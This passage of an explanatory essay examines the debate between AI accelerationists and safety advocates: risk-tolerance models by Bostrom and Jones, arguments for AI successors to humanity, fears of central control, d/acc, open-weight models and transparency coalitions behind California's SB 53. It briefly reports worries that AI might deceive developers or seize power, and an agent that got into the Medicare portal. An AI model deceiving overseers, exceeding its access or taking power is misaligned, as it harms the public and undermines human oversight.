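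Another critic began from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch kills. If so, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal monstrous. Yet it is better than the first for anyone who cares at all about the future, because it guarantees survivors, who could have descendants. So people who reject the second deal should also reject the first.

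Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models are more cautious. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that some people would object to the unequal outcome. The point about killing is the strongest, although developers who knowingly launched a system with such odds would be doing more than allowing technology to advance. The point about equality is weak, since the outcome of the first deal is equal only because everyone is dead. The original objection also applies to his later models, in which launching at the best time can still carry a risk of one in five or more.

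The basic model has only two outcomes, a long life or a quick death. Some readers pointed out that it leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using obedient AI to rule everyone else for ever. It also leaves out an outcome between the two that favours Bostrom's side, in which a superintelligence with the wrong goals doesn't kill everyone. Because this might happen, Bostrom concludes that the tolerable chance of building such a system could be higher than his figures.

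### What more wealth is worth

Accelerationists promise wealth as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk that wealth would justify. He starts with the value Americans place on their own lives, which is about $250,000 for each year of life, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

He first imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as people use it, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The AI is worth using until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point the 1% loss of life offsets the 10% gain. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption stops mattering. If each doubling always adds the same amount of happiness, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in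 three chance of extinction. If happiness has a ceiling, and each doubling closes half of the remaining distance to it, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, they shouldn't start in either case.

In a second model, the risk from AI comes once, when people adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking for each of three benefits.

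| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly: each doubling adds about the same happiness | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster: each doubling halves the distance to a ceiling | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| Faster still: each doubling leaves a quarter of the distance | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the second row, even infinite wealth isn't worth much danger, because by Jones's figures an average American already has six-sevenths of the happiness that unlimited consumption could bring. Ordinary growth will add some of the rest without any risk from AI. Jones finds the top row's answer about infinite consumption unappealing, and economists often use values like those in the lower rows.

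Better health has a much larger effect, because a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both give people more years of life. If AI also halves the death rate, extending the average life in the model from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29.0%. Bostrom's 97% is higher still mainly because he assumes a far larger gain in life and, in that calculation, does not discount later years. Medicine is therefore the accelerationists' best argument for taking large risks. Andreessen's appeal to economic growth justifies only small risks, unless extra wealth continues to benefit people nearly as much once they are rich.

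In Jones's model, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk above 90%, because longer lives benefit all later generations too. This seems to contradict Bostrom's result in *Astronomical Waste* because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, while Bostrom compared arriving sooner with arriving later. If people can wait for a safer version, the longtermist case for waiting applies again. Jones notes that delay may be best when it can lower the risk.

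He also accepts the assumption behind the 97% objection, that a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people don't feel this way, and that their view would lower the cutoffs.

A person who counts only the living can still favour caution. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations count for nothing. The argument for this spending holds whatever the right speed of AI development is, so an accelerationist who thinks the risk is real but worth taking should support it too.

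The people who make this choice may have unusual values. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, quotes Jones's worry that AI entrepreneurs "may not have the average person's risk tolerance". His model also implies that poor people have more reason to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption means more to them. The founders of AI companies are very rich, so if they are keener on the gamble than most people, that can't be the reason. They may like risk, think the risk is small, or expect a larger share of the gains.

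### Whether AI successors would be a good future

In Bostrom's and Jones's models, nothing of value remains once every human is dead. But some people in AI think a future that belonged to machines could be as good as a human one or better, which would make human extinction a smaller loss.

Musk has often described a quarrel he had more than a decade ago with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Musk says that Page called him a "speciesist" for wanting to protect people from digital minds that might replace them, and that the argument was one reason he helped start OpenAI. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), defended a view like Page's in a 2023 talk, arguing that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of trying to prevent it.

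Musk now sounds less certain. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for machine intelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

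*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reprints the post and several alarmed reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post doesn't quite say that, since superintelligence could spread to the stars while people went on living on Earth. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes Musk as recasting his old warning while still worrying about AI safety. But a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main system is running, so his critics had reason to be alarmed by the comparison.

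Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, argues for including AIs without relying on such metaphors. He expects advanced AIs to be conscious and to share many human concepts, even if nobody manages to give them human goals. If a being's welfare matters whatever it is made of, as utilitarians believe, preferring human values to AI values seems arbitrary to him. He would grant AIs rights and some control of the future, much as people hand the world on to children who don't share all their values.

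This changes the impersonal calculation. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity, and half of those disasters would leave behind a civilisation of flourishing machines. Someone who counts the machines' welfare equally would put the chance of losing the future at 10%, not 20%. But that person still has little reason to hurry. If billions of years depend on whether the successors are conscious and have good lives, spending a few decades finding out would be a tiny loss. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and a mistake could fill the universe with machines that feel nothing. Page's side therefore needs another argument for speed, either that delay won't improve the successors or that people now alive need the benefits soon.

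Barnett uses the second argument. He gives a lot of weight to people who already exist, and he thinks curing ageing matters about as much as avoiding extinction. But he says he wouldn't accept a 40-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction to get the cure, although Bostrom's simplest model would allow it. He also expects AIs to work and trade within existing laws instead of seizing power, so he doesn't think he has to choose between them and humanity. MIRI's argument about the limits of trade applies to that forecast too.

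People can raise the objection from human survival while believing that an AI's happiness matters as much as a human's, because they can still think it wrong to kill existing people to make room for new, happier minds. Most moral views forbid this when the new minds are human, and it is hard to see why it would be permissible when they are AIs. Barnett's comparison with children helps his case only if AIs don't kill the older generation, because children inherit the world from parents who die of other causes.

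Safety advocates disagree about successors too. In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander rejects a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI, which he says would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres takes this as a sign that Alexander would welcome the end of the human species, a claim that goes well beyond what Alexander wrote. But Torres also points out that in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a slower and safer arrival, people willingly hand over all power to trustworthy AIs. A reader could support the plan's delay but object to that handover. Someone who wants humans to stay in charge permanently would have to oppose both Barnett and the AI Futures Project.

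Torres says that almost all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth would refuse to let a superintelligence take over, and that advocates of a takeover haven't thought through how it would happen. Torres offers no survey, and people's answers would depend on the question. They might refuse to be ruled by machines and still accept a machine that cured their cancer. Even so, anyone who plans to end human control for everyone should have to show that people agree.

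The other side can also object that the patients who die during a pause, the people Bostrom's surgery is meant for, didn't consent to it. One reply is that people usually need permission to put others in danger but not to withhold a benefit. That reply works better for a company that chooses to wait than for a government that stops others from building something they believe would save lives.

Häggström asks for a majority because he thinks requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. A majority can reasonably decide on taxes or a power station for people who voted against them, but it is much less clear that it could agree to the replacement of humanity on behalf of everyone else.

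## Where they disagree about who should control the technology

Even if a majority voted to delay superintelligence, someone would have to enforce the delay, and many accelerationists fear that enforcer more than they fear superintelligence. In a 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, Vitalik Buterin and Robert Wiblin wondered whether this fear was driving the whole dispute. The two camps publicly argued about technical questions, such as whether an AI might deceive its developers. Wiblin suspected that accelerationists were objecting to any argument that seemed to support central control of chips and algorithms. People on his own side could accept such arguments calmly because they saw central control as the lesser evil.

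Wiblin attributed his trust in authority to growing up in Australia, where the people in charge made mistakes but generally meant well. Buterin, who comes from Russia, pointed out that governments distrust one another too, and that many countries ban American technology partly because they fear American spying. Someone who would let their own government run the world's AI might feel differently if that government were chosen at random from the major ones.

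Part of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often officials and companies abuse power and whether AI would let them keep it forever. But two people who agreed on those facts could still judge the outcomes differently. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction has little reason to accept a large risk of tyranny to remove a small risk of extinction.

### The accelerationist argument

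The case against central control has four premises:

1. Rules on AI give power to whoever enforces them.
2. The largest companies will shape those rules to keep out competitors.
3. A state that can halt AI development can also dominate its citizens.
4. Many competing AIs, in many hands, are safer than a few under central control.

The first premise is true because any enforceable rule gives somebody power, but it largely leaves open how much power and what kind. A food inspector, for example, can close a restaurant but has no authority to run it.

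Andreessen supports the claim about large companies with the story of the Baptists and the bootleggers, which the economist Bruce Yandle made famous in 1983. In Andreessen's version, as Fortune (2023) explains it, devout Baptists wanted Prohibition because they believed alcohol was ruining America, and bootleggers stood to get rich from selling it illegally. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen says AI has both Baptists, who sincerely fear it, and bootleggers, chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and free software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is American banking law after the 2008 crisis, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and left them bigger. Some of that growth, though, came from takeovers during the crisis, before Congress passed the law.

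Regulatory capture of this kind is common enough to take seriously, but someone nearly always profits from a rule, even a good one. Clean-air laws made the air cleaner, for example, and makers of catalytic converters profited from them.

In October 2025, Sacks replied to an essay in which Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature", as 404 Media reported. Sacks accused Anthropic of running a strategy based on fear-mongering and said it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing". A week later, Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted developers with yearly revenue below $500 million, that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that tens of thousands of start-ups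 were its customers. He also said he would prefer one national standard to a collection of state laws.

The exemption answers the charge about start-ups well, but it doesn't rule out a milder kind of capture, in which a company asks for rules that it already follows and its large competitors don't. Judging the company's motive is less useful than checking whether the rule binds it as tightly as its rivals and whether a newcomer could comply. The California law does fairly well on both counts. A ban on freely downloadable models would fail badly, because it would remove a whole class of Anthropic's competitors without burdening Anthropic.

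Events in February 2026 unexpectedly tested the premise about the state. Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump and Pete Hegseth, his defence secretary, blacklisted Anthropic over its "red lines" against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was willing to work with the military. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that it had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

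Accelerationists can reasonably cite this episode as evidence that states will pressure AI companies. But the government could pressure Anthropic simply because it was a large customer, without any AI safety law, so leaving AI unregulated would not have protected the company. The episode is also awkward for Amodei, who less than four months later proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail independent tests (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Be Able to Block New Models*). Under a bad administration, that power would be safe only if the testers and the courts were independent of the administration.

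The remaining option is competition among many AIs, which Buterin calls "polytheistic AI". Each country, company and perhaps person has an AI, so none can take over. He thinks all political experience favours this, but he worries that superintelligence would make the balance unstable. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a leader with a 10% advantage keeps a 10% advantage. But the lead widens if more capable systems also improve faster. If a system twice as capable has twice the percentage growth rate, the same leader will be eleven times as capable as the follower by the time the follower has grown tenfold. A single large breakthrough could also open such a gap overnight.

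So far the competitors have stayed close. This supports the accelerationists for now, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if AI began to improve itself quickly.

### The safety argument

Safety advocates distrust competition for standard economic reasons. A company that delays a release to test it loses customers to one that doesn't, which is the same pressure described in the race argument. The company also keeps the profits from a gamble while other people share the losses. Australian patients, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent that got into the Medicare portal. Courts can correct this for ordinary accidents by making companies pay damages, but they couldn't do so after human extinction.

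Having more developers also increases the chance that one of them will fail. If each of twenty developers independently had a 2% chance of causing a disaster that nobody could contain, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 33%. Accelerationists would say that other people's AIs will contain most failures. They may be right about many kinds of failure, but this calculation includes only the disasters that those AIs could not contain.

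A company also can't reverse a decision to let people download a model. It can correct or switch off the model on its own servers, but not the copies people have downloaded.

None of this shows that a government would do better. Officials can also take risks at other people's expense, and a mistake by a single authority affects everyone. The argument supports some outside check on developers but doesn't establish who should provide it.

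### When the remedy produces what it was meant to prevent

Unchained quotes Buterin complaining that too many of both camps' plans involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it well. One of his examples was OpenAI's board, which was supposed to be a safeguard. Fortune (2023) quotes him calling it undemocratic and unaccountable because of how secretively it had tried to dismiss Altman. The outcome is a problem for accelerationists too, because when the board failed to remove Altman, control passed to him, his investors and his staff, and the public had no more say than before.

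MIRI's worldwide ban would need an authority that could find every large cluster of chips and shut it down. Such an authority would be powerful, though less so than one that ran a superintelligence. The worst version of central control is a project that forbids everyone else's AI and keeps building its own, since it could both stop others and get ahead of them. A ban that also applies to the enforcers is much less dangerous, but harder to get them to accept.

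Unrestricted competition can concentrate power even without a regulator, because the best models need huge numbers of chips and few companies can afford them. Verdon, who debated Buterin on a16z crypto's podcast in March 2026 (*Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*), disagrees. According to MEXC's summary, he thinks broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any regulation can concentrate it. His best evidence is how quickly open models have followed closed ones. But people with a copy of a model may not have the computers to run millions of copies, so AI could spread everywhere while most of the power stayed with the owners of the data centres.

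### Defensive acceleration

Buterin proposed the best-known alternative to both remedies in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Wiblin thinks the essay may be the only one that both Andreessen and a popular account dedicated to fear of AI have shared with approval.

Buterin told Wiblin that accelerationists imagine a person on a single road, with a bear behind and a bright castle ahead, so the only sensible choice is to run. People hostile to technology, he said, imagine a dark castle ahead and a bright one behind. Buterin agrees that there is a bear behind but thinks the road ahead forks, so both standing still and taking the wrong turn are dangerous. In 2024 he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8% or 9%.

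In a follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) argues that people should favour speeding up technologies that improve defence over those that improve the ability to harm, and technologies that spread power over those that concentrate it in an elite. He compares the result to democratic Switzerland and contrasts it with lords in castles, who also had excellent defences. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, prediction markets, and Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to misleading posts. He also mentions cryptographic proofs that let people show they hold a valid government ID without revealing who they are.

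Unlike Andreessen, Buterin doesn't think that maximising profit will automatically produce the right technologies. A filter that stops a virus from spreading through an office protects people who never paid for it, so companies will sell too few. A government or a donor has to pay for the rest.

Bostrom had proposed something similar in 2002 under the name "differential technological development". He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. The order in which they arrive matters because a vaccine that exists a year before an engineered virus is far more useful than one that comes a year after.

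Buterin agrees about the order, but he mostly wants to speed up development, whereas half of Bostrom's principle is about slowing it down. Bostrom's version also has no rule about spreading power. In 2019 Bostrom considered a world in which a small group could easily destroy civilisation, and asked whether anything short of intensive surveillance and effective global government could protect it. He discussed the dangers of such a system at length, but for Buterin it is close to the worst outcome. According to Coinlive, Buterin said in the debate with Verdon that he worried about powerful AI in the wrong hands, but that he lost sleep over AI-enabled authoritarian control that nobody could ever escape.

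Bostrom and Buterin also differ about superintelligence. In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested that it might be better for superintelligence to come before some other dangerous technologies, because a safe superintelligence could help people survive them. Buterin would rather build up defences outside AI, and he hopes that people will eventually merge with AI through devices that connect it to the brain.

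He does accept some slowing. Bitcoinist describes an emergency option from January 2025, in which governments could cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. AI chips would need regular authorisation to keep running, and nobody could authorise one device without authorising them all. This addresses the worry about enforcers, because whoever controlled the switch could not exempt themselves or anyone else. It would work only if every important chip had the mechanism and nobody could remove it, and he admits that getting the world to agree to that would be very hard. In the debate with Verdon, he also said that human-level AI in eight years would be safer than in four, but that a four-hundred-year delay would be unacceptable. Coinlive adds that he doubted whether humanity could choose the eight-year path.

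Whether d/acc works depends on telling protective technologies from dangerous ones. Air filters are easy to classify as protective because they are hard to use in an attack. Vaccines are fairly easy too, although some of the research behind them also teaches people how viruses spread. In software, the distinction mostly disappears. A model that finds security holes for engineers to fix can find the same holes for attackers, so whether it is defensive depends on who gets it first. Even research on making AI obedient can speed up AI development, because an assistant that follows instructions is easier to sell.

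General-purpose AI, the technology that started the argument, is therefore the hardest to classify under d/acc. The approach is still a good guide for biology and infrastructure, where much of the harm would occur.

Two other objections are harder to answer. Many past defences, such as the repair of the ozone layer, succeeded only years after people noticed the damage, which would be too late if the first failure were fatal. And as Buterin acknowledged to Wiblin, defences that take decades to build are of little use if superintelligence is five years away. He replied that his estimates run from five years to five hundred, so work on every timescale makes sense, and that people who want more time should know what they would use it for. In May 2026, on a16z's *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, he was still pursuing the same aim under the name "sanctuary technology", meaning systems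 that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

### The case of open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models. American officials talked about sanctions. On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator signed it. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

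OpenAI signed within days, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had just reported that it and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then the only frontier lab to have declined. Sacks and others repeated the accusation of regulatory capture.

The signatories argue that closed models put critical technology "in the hands of a few providers", that outsiders can't see when those models fail, and that defenders need AI as good as the attackers'. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing the concentration of power. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the *Journal of Democracy*, makes the case for them as a tool for activists under authoritarian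 governments.

In his reply for Anthropic, Amodei concedes a good deal. He says his company has never asked for a ban, that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. He also wants stricter controls on chip exports to China, and action against companies that use the outputs of other companies' models on an industrial scale to train their own.

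This proposal does much better than a ban when judged by who has to obey it, because the tests would apply to Anthropic too. It could still amount to a ban on open models if, for example, the tests required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, since no open model could pass. Both sides have a financial interest in the outcome. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones, so Andreessen's "bootlegger" label could also apply to his own firm's co-signatories.

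Each side accepts part of the other's case. The letter admits that developers can't control weights once they are released, and Amodei admits that openness strengthens competition and gives customers more control. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and about what to do until that is known. The signatories want protections against "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests first. Waiting for evidence of harm is often reasonable when a maker can recall its product, but with open models the evidence may come too late to use. Late in September, for example, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August, posed a major risk of cyberattacks.

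How much a closed model protects people depends partly on how soon an open one catches up. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models were four to seven months behind in cyber abilities. Keeping a new model closed therefore gives defenders roughly that long to prepare. That helps with fixing software but is far too short for biology, where Amodei expects defences against a new virus to take years even in the best case. He worries most about open models in biology, which is also where the case for building Buterin's defences early is strongest.

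D/acc has no simple position on open weights, because two of its aims conflict. Releasing a model spreads power but may also help attackers. The most natural reading is that developers should release ordinary models openly but withhold any model that could help someone cause a pandemic until better defences exist. Buterin's distrust of small groups would then apply to whoever decides which models to withhold. Tests that several independent bodies could run and repeat would give each body less power than a single licensing office would have.

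American rules alone would not cover most of the models in question. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and wants the United States to make safer ones of its own. Amodei says testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability". In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two.

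## What the split means for alliances on AI oversight

The companies that signed Nvidia's letter on open-weight models had little in common except the rule they opposed. OpenAI signed it despite its own warnings about powerful open models. This is consistent with one of the main theories of alliances in political science, which holds that people team up over what they want a government to do, and that a shared view of where history is heading matters much less.

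### What alliances form around

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created that theory, the advocacy coalition framework, in the 1980s to explain policy disputes that last a decade or more. As Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) explain in *The advocacy coalition framework*, the theory sorts beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much liberty matters compared with safety. Policy core beliefs concern a single field of policy, and the obvious one for AI is whether anyone outside a company should be able to stop it from releasing a model. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as how much revenue a company must have before a law applies to it. A coalition is a group of people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions. The framework predicts that they will compromise on details before they compromise on the policy core.

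Verdon and Yudkowsky both believe that AI will transform the world, that it is hard to stop and that an immense future is at stake. These are not policy beliefs in this sense, and the two men disagree about whether anyone should stop an AI company. The framework therefore predicts that they will be opponents for years. It also predicts a "devil shift", in which people exaggerate the other side's power and malice. Musk's theory that someone had long been planning Coxon's resignation is a fair example.

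Studies of these predictions have had mixed results, with some coalitions holding together and others losing members. The predictions may also fit AI badly because the subject is so new. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of organisations involved in three Swiss disputes, over fracking, food waste and antibiotic resistance, where little or no policy existed yet. In the fracking dispute, six green organisations shared the same core priorities but did not form their own bloc. Instead, they sided with twelve organisations that had different priorities but also favoured restrictions. In the antibiotics dispute, five organisations that opposed market-based rules had 24% of the possible working ties with the majority, while the majority's own members had 16% of the possible ties with one another.

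Organisations' core beliefs were a poor predictor of which ones worked together, a pattern researchers call "coalitions of convenience". The samples were small, from 22 to 47 organisations, and the food waste case only partly supported this finding. But American AI policy in 2025 looked rather like the disputes studied. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the main fight was over whether the states could pass their own.

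People in legal disputes also often agree on a result, and on a fairly modest reason for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

Stix and Maas (2021) applied this idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted researchers who study present harms to cooperate with those who study advanced AI. They recommended such agreements where nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon and the practical problem can't wait. Their most encouraging precedent is the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists agreed on concrete goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. Their cautionary example is nanotechnology,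 where a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left outsiders with a caricature of the whole field.

Accelerationists are harder partners than the ones Stix and Maas had in mind, who all wanted some kind of AI policy. Stix and Maas admit that calling a problem urgent already takes a side, and many accelerationists deny that AI urgently needs new rules. Stix and Maas also describe three ways these agreements can fail. The partners may never have worked out where their agreement ends, so it can break suddenly. A quick deal may cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or the partners may settle on a phrase like "responsible AI development", which commits them to nothing.

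### How much agreement each measure needs

The measures that people most often propose ask supporters to agree on very different amounts.

| Measure | What a supporter has to believe | What supporters can leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about models and safety plans | Outsiders know too little, and disclosure won't give much away to rivals | How dangerous AI is, how far it will go and how fast it should come |
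| Incident reporting | Failures affect people outside the company, and others can learn from them | Whether the worst failure would come with any warning |
| Whistleblower protection | Companies sometimes hide what their staff know | Nearly everything about the future of AI |
| Outside testing | Tests can find dangers before release, and the testers are independent | Whether the main danger is extinction or ordinary crime |
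| Licensing | The danger justifies asking permission first, and officials won't abuse the power to refuse | How long a delay would be worthwhile |
| A pause | The danger is large, waiting reduces it, rivals will stop too and the benefits can wait | Why the benefits can wait |

People can support the first three without expecting superintelligence. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* presents this as an advantage. It acknowledges that people disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe, and argues that disclosure would give policymakers the evidence to decide whether further rules are needed.

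Alliances on AI oversight first come under strain over outside testing. Testing is a form of transparency if a company only has to publish the results. But if a model has to pass before release, the test works much like a licence, and support for it depends on who runs it and who can act on a failure. This is why Amodei and the signatories of the open-weights letter disagreed about testing despite agreeing about much else.

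People who expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone rich would give up a great deal by accepting a pause. Safety advocates who want a ban may therefore find their most willing allies among people who expect AI mainly to take jobs and raise electricity bills, since they don't believe in the wonderful future that Shear and Verdon both hope for and would lose nothing by waiting.

### Two joint proposals

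In October 2024 Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a proposal together. They had just been on opposite sides of the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Kokotajlo supported it and Ball opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) contains the four measures on which they agreed:

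- **Capabilities:** when a company first sees a major new ability in a model, it tells the public. It could report through the government's AI Safety Institute and stay anonymous.
- **Goals:** companies publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- **Safety cases:** companies publish their reasons for thinking that a model won't cause a catastrophe, with trade secrets removed.
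- **Whistleblowers:** the law protects employees who report violations or extreme risks, roughly as SB 1047 would have done.

No regulator would have to approve the safety cases, so a company could publish a bad one and carry on. This is presumably why Ball could accept the plan. Ball and Kokotajlo also worried that a few companies and senior officials might secretly build something that could change the world. People who fear the state can share that worry with people who fear AI.

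Their shared premises probably made the conversation easier. They wrote that almost everyone in the AI community hopes for great technological progress, and that the two sides were "probably long-run allies". But their argument starts from uncertainty about how much AI will matter. They list forecasts in which it matters about as much as word processing, smartphones, or the arrival of a new species, and argue that the public needs to know which forecast is coming true. A reader who expects AI to matter about as much as word processing can accept that argument.

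Ball still supported some regulation afterwards. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers as a whole rather than to particular models or uses. He then joined the White House science office, which put a co-author of the transparency plan inside an administration that wanted few rules. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* names him, Kokotajlo and Yoshua Bengio as members of a growing coalition for transparency. It also reports a serious concern that companies may have no time to act on what they disclose if AI improves as fast as Amodei predicts. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that Anthropic had no plan for reaching the security it would need by Amodei's date of 2026.

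By July 2026, the point where the agreement might end was clearer. The AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo belongs, proposed a delay until 2040 that would force transparency and, Axios reported, spread power across more companies and countries. Disclosure had become part of a plan to slow the technology down for Kokotajlo, while for Ball it could be a reason to wait before regulating. They could support the same transparency law today and fight over the next one, which is the kind of sudden break that Stix and Maas warned about.

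The second proposal brought together people who had much less in common. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop at which people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted a statement that *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* jointly published that November. Coalition theorists would call Carlini a policy broker, someone whose main concern is to keep a conflict within limits and reach a reasonable solution. They also expect opponents to learn from each other most readily when the conflict is moderate and professional norms govern the discussion, and a research workshop comes close to meeting those conditions.

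Lifland and colleagues go further than Ball and Kokotajlo did. They want independent auditors to evaluate systems during training as well as at the end, legal protection for outside researchers who study safety, and enough expertise in government to follow what companies are doing. They say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that it may not have the goals its developers intended, and should not give current systems control of data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. They also think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, a view accelerationists would welcome.

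The two sides want the same audits, but from different premises and for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor call the rejection of technological determinism a core premise of their essay, and they doubt that self-improvement will produce superintelligence. They expect outside controls to keep working, while *AI 2027* expects most of them to fail once systems become superhuman. The word "current" also hides a disagreement about later systems. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that people might sensibly hand important decisions to AI later, after rigorous proof that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a human job.

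The statement is good evidence that people can agree about oversight without agreeing about the future. It is weaker evidence about accelerationists, because none of the five signatories who wrote *AI 2027* or *AI as Normal Technology* is an accelerationist.

### How California got a law

SB 1047 had already produced odd alliances that had little to do with party membership. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists Hinton, Bengio, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, Musk, and Hollywood actors and unions among the bill's supporters. It also lists OpenAI, although the company opposed the bill. Other opponents included Meta, Google, Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna, a progressive congressman from Silicon Valley. Musk and Hinton shared a fear of advanced AI, while the actors had their own reasons, since AI can imitate their faces and voices. Pelosi and Khanna both represented districts with many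 technology companies.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had publicly opposed the bill. Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues (2025) published the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. According to a summary of the report, its recommendations informed the final provisions of SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

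SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. These are the first three measures in the table. The state does not license models or decide whether one is safe enough to release. People who could not agree on a general duty to prevent catastrophe moved to particular duties to disclose, which is the step Sunstein describes.

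Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal rules instead of a collection of state ones. These companies all believe AI will transform the world, so that belief can't explain why their positions differ. Self-interest explains more, since Anthropic already published most of what the law requires and could comply at little cost. But the same was true of OpenAI, which still preferred to deal with the federal government. Anthropic probably also supported the bill because it feared AI and was confident that some rules would help.

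### Ninety-nine senators

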